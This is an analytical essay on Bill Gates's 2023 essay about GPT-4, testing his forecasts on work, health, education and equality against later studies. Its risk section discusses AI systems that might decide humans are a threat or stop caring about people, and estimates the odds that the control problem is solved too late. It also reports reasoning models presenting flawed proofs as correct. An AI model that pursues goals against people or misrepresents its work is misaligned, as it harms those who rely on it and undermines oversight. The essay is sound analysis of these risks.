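# Bill Gates's 2023 essay "The Age of AI has begun": its claims, its optimism and how both have held up

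## What did Gates see, and what did he write?

Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft in 1975 and by 2023 worked full time in philanthropy, published *The Age of AI has begun* on his personal website, GatesNotes, on 21 March 2023. Fortune covered the essay the same day in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’* (Prakash, 2023). Six months earlier, the AI company OpenAI had shown Gates a program that could pass a college-level biology exam. He called it the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, the windows, icons and menus that replaced typed commands. Most of the essay is about what such programs might do for work, health and schooling over the next five to ten years, especially for people with little money.

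The program was an early version of GPT-4, though Gates wrote only "GPT". GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write and reason in words. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, a week before the essay. Many readers already knew the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, which had come out in November 2022 and used a weaker model.

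### Gates and OpenAI before 2022

Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020, and in 2023 he co-chaired the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which works on health in poor countries and on education in the United States. He told Alex Konrad of Forbes in February 2023 that he still spent perhaps 10% of his time with Microsoft's product groups, and that chief executive Satya Nadella still took his advice on technology. By then Microsoft was a major backer of OpenAI, having invested $1 billion in 2019 and recently announced a much larger deal. Gates did not mention the investment in the essay, although he used Microsoft's Office programs as an example of where the models would be used.

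Gates had been meeting OpenAI's staff since 2016, and for years he doubted that the language models would achieve much. In an episode of the Microsoft Research podcast *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he remembered going to see GPT-2, a robot arm and programs that played the video game Dota. He did not expect the language models, even GPT-3, to learn the way a person learns from a biology book, gaining knowledge that can be used to pass a test or devise a new medicine. He thought a machine would need explicit knowledge representation, which means storing facts and the relations between them in a form that a program can look up and combine by rules of logic. A language model's knowledge is instead spread across billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can easily point to where it keeps, say, a president's birthday.

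Nadella remembers Gates expressing a blunter doubt about the first OpenAI investment: "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*. Nadella was recalling the remark six years later, in 2025, and prefaced it with "I think". He spoke at about the time OpenAI's restructuring gave Microsoft a stake worth some $135 billion. He also mentioned that OpenAI was a nonprofit when Microsoft first invested, so Gates may have worried about the money at least as much as the science. Gates had also heard a reason to invest in AI. In 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent him and Nadella a four-page email saying he was "very, very worried" by competitors' progress. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, credits that exchange with starting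 the company's AI investment.

### The challenge and the demonstration

Gates had described his test years before, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in February 2017. Asked which advance he most wanted to see in his lifetime, he chose computers that read and understand information as people do. He wrote that computers could not yet represent knowledge, so they could not read a textbook and pass a test. The World Economic Forum's *The breakthrough Bill Gates is waiting for* (2017) reproduces the answer. In a later talk, which Computer Weekly covered, he traced the problem to his student days, when he wondered what data structures could hold a biology textbook well enough for a computer to beat any student who had read it.

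Gates challenged OpenAI in June 2022. The company kept showing him its model, but he thought of it as "kind of an idiot savant", he told Sal Khan, founder of the free online school Khan Academy, on his podcast *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023). He told OpenAI he would pay no attention until the model got a 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam. AP exams are US exams in college-level subjects for secondary-school students, marked from 1 to 5. Gates wrote in the essay that he picked biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as recall, and he wanted the model to answer questions it had not specifically trained for. He told Konrad, more strongly, that a pass would convince him that the model could represent things "in a deeply abstract form", beyond mere statistics. He expected to wait two or three years.

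That summer OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, were looking for material and wrote to Khan, whose organisation had thousands of college-level biology questions. In *Brave New Words*, Khan (2024) describes the meeting that followed. They showed him an AP question from the website of the College Board, which runs the exams. Khan answered C, and the model also got it right. At his request, it explained the answer and what was wrong with each of the other choices, then wrote a new question, followed by ten more. Khan did not learn why they had chosen biology until he visited Gates two months later.

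In late August Altman and Brockman told Gates they had something to show him, and in early September about thirty people gathered at his house. According to the essay, the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from the exam right, then wrote answers to six open-ended questions. An outside expert gave the test a score of 5. The group then asked the model a non-scientific question, which was what you say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought the reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given.

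Gates has told the story often since, and the details vary. In the essay and the conversation with Khan, the demonstration came roughly three months after the challenge. On the Microsoft podcast it came after about six months, and in the talk that Computer Weekly covered it came within eight. He also said in that talk that the guests asked about 20 questions on the night, so they may have seen only some of the sixty answered. The essay is the earliest detailed account and probably the most reliable for numbers. His later recollection on the Microsoft podcast that the model got one question totally wrong fits the essay well. He said the guests at first assumed the mistake was theirs because the other answers were so good, but the cause turned out to be a weakness in maths.

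### What a 5 in biology meant

Gates neither printed the model's answers nor named the examiner. The nearest thing to a public check is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which accompanied the finished model. OpenAI ran GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on simulated versions of some thirty exams, scored them by each exam's own rules, and estimated where each result would fall among human candidates. A few of the results, with percentiles in brackets:

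| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP Biology | 4 (62nd–85th) | 5 (85th–100th) |
| USA Biology Olympiad, 2020 semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0th–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

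GPT-4 scored a 5 on the AP Biology exam, but GPT-3.5 had already scored a 4. About 15% of human candidates get a 5, so the top mark covers a wide range of ability. The Biology Olympiad is better evidence of a leap, because GPT-3.5 did worse than two thirds of the contestants and GPT-4 beat nearly all of them. Progress was uneven, though, and GPT-4 still scored near the bottom in English literature and competitive programming.

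A good score means less if the questions were in the model's training data. OpenAI reported that it did no specific training for the exams, and it checked how many of the questions had appeared in the training data. For AP Biology the figure was about 1%, and the score without those questions was still a 5. This is reassuring, but such a check can't easily rule out that the data contained reworded versions of the questions, especially since textbooks and revision sites cover the same biology many times.

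On Gates's podcast, Khan recalled that in the summer of 2022 OpenAI asked to use his questions to "either evaluate or train" the model; Khan's book mentions only evaluation. If some of the questions were used for training, the model had been prepared for its exam, which Gates had wanted to avoid. I would not make too much of this, since a student who practises on old questions still learns some biology, but it makes the September result a little weaker than Gates's account suggests.

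The demonstration did overturn Gates's own theory that a machine would need explicit knowledge representation to master a biology textbook, since GPT-4 managed without it. Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, described a similar experience soon afterwards on the Microsoft podcast. He had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type could never reason, and he brought Gates a problem he thought no language model could solve. Gates suggested trying it on the new model, which solved it immediately.

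The exam result is less clear evidence of what else the model can do. Examiners can judge a student's broader ability from a few dozen questions because a student who can answer them can usually do much else. That inference is shaky for a language model. Gates told Konrad that the models got Sudoku puzzles wrong and then produced the explanation that they had "mistyped". For much the same reason, Bubeck considers the US medical licensing exam a great test for people but a poor one for an AI.

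The exam also covered only part of what Gates had asked for. He had wanted knowledge that could lead to new medicines, which AP Biology does not test for. In February 2023 he thought AI was nowhere close to scientific invention, though it might get there in five or ten years. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 produced hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and did not learn from experience. The score of 5 therefore measured what the model had learned in training, and gave Gates little evidence of whether it could go on to study something new. The answer about the sick child was only one reply, and the people judging it had just watched the model ace a biology exam.

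### The essay

Gates opened with two demonstrations that had struck him as revolutionary. The first was in 1980, when the programmer Charles Simonyi showed him a graphical user interface, and the ideas they had afterwards helped set Microsoft's agenda for 15 years. The second was the evening with GPT. (By August 2026 he counted a third, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).) The essay then runs in this order, with word counts for each part:

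| Part | Matter | Words | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | The two demonstrations; health, schooling and climate | 845 | 23% |
| Definitions | AI and AGI | 236 | 7% |
| Productivity | Office work, personal and company agents | 624 | 17% |
| Health | Care and medical research, mainly for poor countries | 486 | 14% |
| Education | Tutoring software and help for teachers | 370 | 10% |
| Risks | Errors, misuse, loss of control | 534 | 15% |
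| Next frontiers | New chips and companies; three principles | 504 | 14% |

Gates defined artificial intelligence as a model that solves a specific problem or provides a particular service. He put ChatGPT in this class because it was learning to chat better but could not learn other tasks. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can learn any task or subject. He wrote that AGI did not exist yet and that people in the industry disagreed about whether anyone could create it.

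The first definition is narrower than the usual one, and it doesn't fit the GPT-4 he had seen well. The model wasn't built specifically for biology, and it also took a bar exam, a calculus exam and a sommelier's theory test, and answered a question about what to say to the father of a sick child. Classing it with single-purpose software made AGI look further off than the demonstration suggested. This matters for his later passage on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking.

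Gates's main time frame was five to ten years, which means March 2028 to March 2033 and has not begun as of December 2026. Two of his estimates fall outside that period. He expected developers to largely fix the models' factual and mathematical errors in less than two years, and he put a very powerful AGI anywhere from a decade to a century away.

Much of the essay's optimism comes from the technologies to which Gates compared AI. He ranked it with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the Internet and the mobile phone. The subtitle, which a LessWrong post linking to *The Age of AI has begun* preserves, repeats the last two. He had been making this comparison for some weeks, and *Bill Gates says A.I. like ChatGPT is ‘every bit as important’* (Mollman, 2023) reported it from the Forbes interview. GeekWire pointed out that it came from a pivotal figure in the rise of the graphical user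 interface. Most readers would count all these technologies as gains, and nobody had seriously worried about losing control of them, so a comparison with nuclear energy, for example, would have set different expectations for the essay.

The essay's order and proportions also reflect its optimism. Gates acknowledged early on that AI makes people uneasy, then said he would first discuss how it could help. Work, health and education take up 1,480 words, about 41% of the text, before the section on risk begins. In that section, loss of control and superintelligence get 338 words, or 9% of the essay, including a paragraph that recommends three books. The threat from people who misuse AI gets 45 words. These counts somewhat understate his attention to risk, since he also raised bias, privacy, job losses and medical mistakes in other sections. But a good part of the risk section is reassurance,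 including his judgement that loss of control was no more urgent than it had been a few months before.

He closed with three principles for the public debate. The first was to balance fears about AI against its ability to improve people's lives, by guarding against the risks and spreading the benefits widely. The second was that governments and philanthropy would have to direct AI towards reducing inequity, his word for unfair differences in health, schooling and income between rich and poor. Market forces would not naturally produce AI that helps the poorest, he wrote, and "the opposite is more likely".

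The third principle was to remember that AI was only at its beginning: "Whatever limitations it has today will be gone before we know it." This is more a forecast than a principle, and Gates offered it as encouragement. But a few paragraphs earlier, he had used two of those limitations to argue that strong AI was not substantially closer: AI did not control the physical world and could not set its own goals.

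## What did it promise for work, health, education and equality, and what has happened?

The period covered by Gates's forecasts does not begin until 2028, so a forecast that looks weak in December 2026 may still prove correct. But researchers have now tested AI in call centres, clinics and schools, and their results give some idea of which forecasts are on track.

### Work

Gates wrote that using GPT would increasingly be "like having a white-collar worker available to help you". He expected early uses in sales, customer service and document handling. Companies in these fields already train new staff on examples of good and bad work, and he thought they would soon use the same examples to train AI.

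*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), first drafted a month after the essay, tested something very close to this. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the study could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The best agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

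Judging by the chat logs, weaker agents seem to have started writing more like stronger ones, so the assistant was probably spreading good practice as Gates described. The assistant was built on GPT-3, a weaker model than the one he had seen, so his forecast for this kind of work was already coming true when he made it.

The gain does not carry over to every call centre. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved interactions with customers but did not resolve more of their problems. It also disrupted the work of the top performers.

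Both studies kept a person in charge of the conversation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) can do the whole job alone. Its 240 freelance projects include animations, floor plans and data analyses, and most were bought from the professionals who had done them. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent got the original brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

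In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By November 2026, the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* had reached 41.3%, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early rise came from giving the agents better tools and support. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, which is not much less than the median human fee. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require talking with the client, so 41% of its projects is a good deal less than 41% of jobs. Even so, a sixteenfold rise in about a year is very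 fast.

It is also a different result from the one Gates described. His essay is about AI that helps an employee, and a model that can finish four in ten freelance commissions is a competitor to the freelancer. (By 2026 he expected far fewer jobs.)

Gates was right about personal agents, and they arrived before his time frame ran out. He wrote that an assistant that could read your email, know your meetings and work across your devices was "not feasible yet" because of the cost of training and running the models. Anthropic now describes an agent that can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents. In the same table, Fable 5.2 completes 89.3% of the tasks on part of OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, the best score is only 53.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so an assistant at that level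 can do a lot of work but somebody still has to check it.

His economic argument is harder to support. Gates wrote that when productivity rises, society benefits because people are free to do other things, such as teaching, caring for patients and supporting the elderly. US nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the American average since the 1940s, and slightly below the 2.2% that the bureau gave for the previous quarter in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher figure from the same bureau, but that is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, and such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

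AI may be raising productivity in some firms without yet showing up in the total, which also depends on other factors. Economists who spoke to Marketplace for *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) pointed to weak hiring, which held down hours worked while output grew. Pay was not keeping up with inflation, and Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo said workers did not seem to be the ones benefiting. Few people were changing jobs, so there was no large movement from offices into classrooms and care homes. If care work does grow, an ageing population would explain at least part of the growth.

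On work, then, Gates was right about the tools, while the wider benefit he expected from them has yet to appear.

### Health

Gates expected AI to handle paperwork for health workers and make those in poor countries more productive. He also expected it to help patients decide whether they needed treatment and to "dramatically accelerate" medical breakthroughs. He wrote that 5 million children under the age of 5 die each year, nearly all in poor countries, and found it hard to imagine a better use of AI than preventing those deaths.

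He added that people would need to see evidence that medical AI was beneficial overall. The best evidence so far on whether AI helps health workers comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

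*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported on the first large study, which Penda and OpenAI carried out together. A randomised trial followed, with money from the Gates Foundation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported the result in Nature Medicine.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
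| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinical officers, 16 clinics |
| Quality of care, judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high |
| How patients fared | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
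| Clear difference for patients? | No | No |

In the trial, treatment counted as a failure if within 14 days the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, reports a 23% decrease in failures with AI that was not statistically significant. The raw count was slightly higher with AI, at 102 against 94. The decrease appears only after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. That adjustment is reasonable, since some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other, but a result that changes direction with the adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

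The trial does not show that the tool is useless either. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, a large effect to expect from a program that comments on notes. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

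The improvement in the notes may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing, because the software let clinical officers copy AI suggestions into the records that the six doctors graded. When the researchers looked at what officers did, they found no clear improvement in the choice of antibiotics, the use of malaria drugs, or the treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition. One possible reason is that officers often did not act on the advice. The doctors rated about 92% of a sample of red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 20% of them in full.

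AI Consult was cheap, at 4 cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. But Gates wanted AI to help scarce health workers reach more people, and the tool did not save them time. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and visits with AI tended to run slightly longer. The trial also did not test whether AI could widen access to care, because everyone in it had already reached a city clinic with electronic records and regular audits. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who was not involved, told NPR that wider access was the possibility that excited him most.

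The foundation is expanding such tools even though the best trial did not find that they benefited patients. In January 2026 it and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. Nature Medicine accepted the Penda paper five months later, but the foundation, as the funder, may well have already known the result. The programme could still be worthwhile if it reaches people who now get no care, or if newer models do better than GPT-4o.

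Patients using AI on their own have had less success than Gates hoped. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 British adults medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. When given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models named one in roughly a third of cases, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a web search. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. Models have improved since, but greater medical knowledge would not fix the part of this problem that comes from how people and models communicate.

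It is too early to judge the essay's claims about drugs. A promising early case is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's biological target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients in China, published in 2025, lung function improved in those on the highest dose and declined slightly in those on a placebo. The trial was too small to establish whether the drug works, and rentosertib does not treat AIDS, tuberculosis or malaria, the diseases for which Gates wanted these AI tools.

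The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers* report of December 2025 projected that child deaths, which Gates most wanted AI to reduce, would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. Aid for health had fallen by more than a quarter in a year, and the foundation blamed the cuts for much of the rise. AI did not cause it, and no study shows that AI has lowered child deaths anywhere. The Penda trial could not have shown such an effect, since fewer than a quarter of its patients were under 5 and only six people of any age died.

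### Education

Gates admitted that computers had done little for students' achievement. He thought AI would change this in five to ten years, with software that learns a pupil's interests, detects when attention slips and gives immediate feedback. In the United States he cared most about mathematics, where scores were falling, especially among Black, Latino and low-income students. He wrote that AI "can help turn that trend around".

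The most encouraging trial took place in Nigeria, far from the schools Gates had in mind. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week after-school programme for first-year senior secondary students in Edo State. The students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Those offered the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The gain in English alone was smaller, at 0.23 standard deviations.

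These are large effects for six weeks. But the comparison group had no after-school programme, so the result combines the effect of the AI with that of extra lessons and a teacher's attention. The trial shows that the whole package worked, which is useful to a school system deciding whether to buy it, but doesn't show whether the software did better than a teacher with the same hours and a textbook.

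In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) measured how students performed while practising with AI and how they did afterwards without it. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in class, either with only their notes and textbook or with one of two versions of GPT-4. Many of those given the version that worked like ordinary ChatGPT simply asked it for the answers. That group solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than the textbook group, but then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI.

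The second version had teachers' notes on each problem and instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Practice scores rose by 127%, but exam scores were about the same as the textbook group's. Careful design therefore removed the harm but did not produce the lasting gain Gates was counting on. The support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues did keep some of their improvement when the software went down. They had months of practice with real customers, whereas the Turkish students had four sessions, so a longer school trial might find a lasting gain.

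The national scores show no turnaround yet. In the 2024 National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main US measure, the average mathematics score for 13- and 14-year-olds was the same as in 2022 and eight points below 2019. Younger pupils had recovered a little. Students in their final year had their lowest average since the current version of the test began in 2005. The tests took place within a year of GPT-4's release, which is too early for the results to count against Gates's forecast, but they give a starting point for judging it. Scores began falling about a decade before ChatGPT, and AI would have to overcome whatever caused the decline.

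It is too early to judge the forecast for education, but the Turkish result is a reason for doubt. The harmful version was the one most like the chatbots that students already use at home.

### Equality

Gates's claim about equality was partly a warning: without public and charitable money, the market would leave the poorest behind.

Use of AI has followed income, as he feared. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that a country's GDP per person still largely explains how much its people use the company's chatbot, Claude. Differences between American states were shrinking and would disappear in two to five years at the current pace, but differences between countries were not shrinking. Claude is only one product, and not the most popular, but Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* used a broader measure and found much the same. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age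 people in richer countries used generative AI, against 14.1% in poorer ones, and the gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months.

The trials only partly support his claim about markets. The Kenyan clinics and the Nigerian schools both used general-purpose commercial models that OpenAI had built for paying customers elsewhere. The market had therefore already produced the expensive part, though not for the poorest, and running it in Nairobi cost a few cents per patient. Public and charitable money paid for much of the remaining work, which was adapting the models to local conditions and testing whether they helped. Gates was probably right that companies would not have done this work unprompted, but there was less of it to do than he implied.

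Critics doubt that Gates's foundation should fill this gap. In August 2023 the foundation announced about $5 million for 48 projects using large language models in low- and middle-income countries. Shaffer, Alenichev and Faure replied in *The Gates Foundation's new AI initiative* (BMJ Global Health, 2023) that pushing such tools into fragile health systems risked doing far more harm than good. They argued that models trained on biased data would reproduce the bias, and that the people affected would have little democratic control over the technology. They also objected to the idea that AI could let poor countries bypass inequalities that have political and economic causes.

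The foundation answers that the technology will spread in any case, and that without such funding rich countries will design it for themselves. It gave the grants to researchers in the countries concerned so that they could work on local problems. The Penda trial partly supports this defence. Kenyan researchers led it, Kenyan doctors judged the results, and the foundation's money paid for a careful study with disappointing findings. The reviewers found few dangerous suggestions, so the critics' worst fears did not come true in that trial.

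The critics have a stronger case on the state of health systems. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier program without AI, together with other efforts to improve care, had already raised its compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. A rural clinic with unreliable electricity and paper files cannot buy those records and improvements for 4 cents a patient. It might have more to gain from good advice, as Agweyu and colleagues point out, but somebody would first have to pay for the computers, the connection and the staff, which shrinking aid budgets make harder to afford.

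## What did it say about risk and superintelligence, and does the reasoning hold?

Gates's section on risk deals with errors by the models, harm by people who misuse them, and loss of control.

### Errors "largely fixed in less than two years"

Gates gave two examples of errors. A chatbot might recommend hotels that do not exist, or it might get maths problems wrong because it struggles with abstract reasoning. He wrote that none of these problems were "fundamental limitations" and predicted that they would be largely fixed by March 2025.

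On hard mathematics, his prediction came true a few months late. The USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest that requires full written proofs, took place in the same week as the deadline. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave its six problems to the leading reasoning models, which scored less than 5% on average and usually presented their flawed proofs as correct. That July, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on that year's papers, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Gates may have had simpler problems in mind, though,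 and the models of March 2025 could already do most school mathematics.

Factual errors were further from fixed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released three weeks before the deadline, gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions on SimpleQA, the company's own test of short factual questions. OpenAI had chosen questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so the figure overstates how often people met such errors in ordinary use, but it would still be generous to call the problem "largely fixed".

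The models of late 2026 are much better, but they still make odd mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

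The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it also makes the models look worse than they are in normal use. But small error rates add up over a long task. If each step has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an agent has about a 22% chance of completing fifty steps without a mistake.

Gates was therefore too early on the date but mostly right that the errors were not fundamental, at least in mathematics.

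### People who misuse AI

Gates raised "the threat posed by humans armed with AI" but gave no example of it. He wrote that people could use AI, like most inventions, for good or malign purposes, and that governments needed to work with companies to limit the risks.

The lack of detail is surprising because Gates had warned about pandemics since 2015, and a week before the essay came out, OpenAI had published results from outside experts who tested whether GPT-4 could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. In January 2026 Gates himself wrote that a non-government group using open-source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon was "an even greater risk" than a natural pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). The 2023 passage doesn't contradict this, but readers could not have learned from it which kinds of misuse to worry about or how much.

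### "No more urgent"

On loss of control, Gates asked whether a machine could decide that humans are a threat, conclude that its interests differ from ours, or simply stop caring about us. "Possibly," he answered, "but this problem is no more urgent today" than before the advances of the previous few months. He reasoned that none of those advances had brought us substantially closer to strong AI, meaning systems that could probably set their own goals.

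The phrase "no more urgent" leaves open how urgent the problem was to begin with. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015, Gates had said that superintelligence concerned him and that he didn't "understand why some people are not concerned", so the phrase could mean that the problem was as serious as ever. But it reads more like reassurance because it comes straight after "Possibly, but".

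Gates wrote that a very powerful AGI could be "a decade away or a century away". Whether the essay should reassure anyone depends on whether the control problem can be solved before then. Solving it means finding a way to make sure that a very capable AI keeps doing what people want and that they can correct it. In 2023, nobody knew how long that would take or when such an AI would arrive.

Suppose that AGI is as likely to arrive between 10 and 20 years from now as between 20 and 40, or between 40 and 80. This is a log-uniform distribution over the range of 10 to 100 years, so the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is log(*t*/10) / log(100/10). If a solution takes 15 years, the chance that AGI arrives first is log(1.5) / log(10), or about 18%.

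Then GPT-4 passes the biology exam about two years sooner than Gates had expected. A cautious response would be to move every possible date for AGI two years closer, which raises the chance of being too late to 23%. A bolder one would be to conclude that the whole field is moving twice as fast as he had thought. The range becomes 5 to 50 years, and the chance rises to 48%. The table gives the same calculation for easier and harder versions of the control problem:

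| Years a solution needs | AGI in 10 to 100 years | Every date two years earlier | AGI in 5 to 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 15 | 18% | 23% | 48% |
| 30 | 48% | 51% | 78% |

These inputs are only illustrative, and one exam is weak evidence for halving a forecast. But an early result should shift the estimate at least a little, and almost any shift makes the problem more urgent. Even in the first column, someone who accepts Gates's range and thinks the control problem might take 30 years already faces about even odds of a solution coming too late.

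One reply is that better models may also bring a solution closer, because researchers can run experiments on GPT-4, which they could not do on an imaginary superintelligence, and can use such models to help with the research. If the 15 years also halved, the chance of being too late would go back to 18%. Gates did not make this argument, which would have needed evidence that safety research was speeding up as much as model development.

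Gates's own account of superintelligence makes the problem more urgent. He pointed out that signals in the brain travel at 1/100,000th of the speed of signals in a silicon chip. Once developers had a general learning algorithm, he wrote, a computer could run it with no practical limits on memory or speed. Signal speed is a crude measure of thinking, since the brain does so much in parallel. But if Gates was right, a system far beyond human ability would soon follow the first general one, so people would need a solution before the first one arrived.

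### Were language models a step towards strong AI?

The best defence of Gates is that language models might not lead to strong AI. If strong AI needs some quite different invention, a language model passing an exam is almost no evidence of when that invention will come. Serious researchers held this view, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought that some kind of deep learning would lead to AGI but that large language models were a dead end.

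However, the defence works only for someone who is nearly sure it is right. Someone who gives language models only a 30% chance of leading to strong AI should put 30% weight on the faster range in the table and 70% on the slower one. That raises the chance of being too late from 18% to about 27%, an increase of half, even though this person thinks the advance is probably irrelevant.

Gates also had less reason than most people to be sure, since he had just been wrong about what language models could do.

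Gates also wrote that ChatGPT "can't learn other tasks", yet GPT-4's answers to unfamiliar questions had stunned him. He was right in a narrow sense, because a language model's internal numbers stay fixed once training ends, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless developers add some form of memory. Within a conversation, however, it can pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples. This was the main finding of OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A program that can do this is at least a step towards AGI as Gates defined it.

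Gates set out the defence more fully in June 2024. He said developers could get "two more turns of the crank" from building bigger language models, but would run out of data before they reached AGI. Kahn (2024) reported in *A former OpenAI researcher sees a clear path to AGI this decade* that Gates thought the missing ingredient was metacognition, a system's ability to reason about its own thinking and learning. Kahn added that nobody knew how to build it.

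The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the remark "a huge breath of fresh air" and agreed with it completely. But he did not see why anyone should wait to work on metacognition, when two more rounds of scaling would probably cost more than $100 billion. He also thought that metacognition would need explicit symbols, the building blocks of older AI programs, a view close to Gates's own theory before the biology exam.

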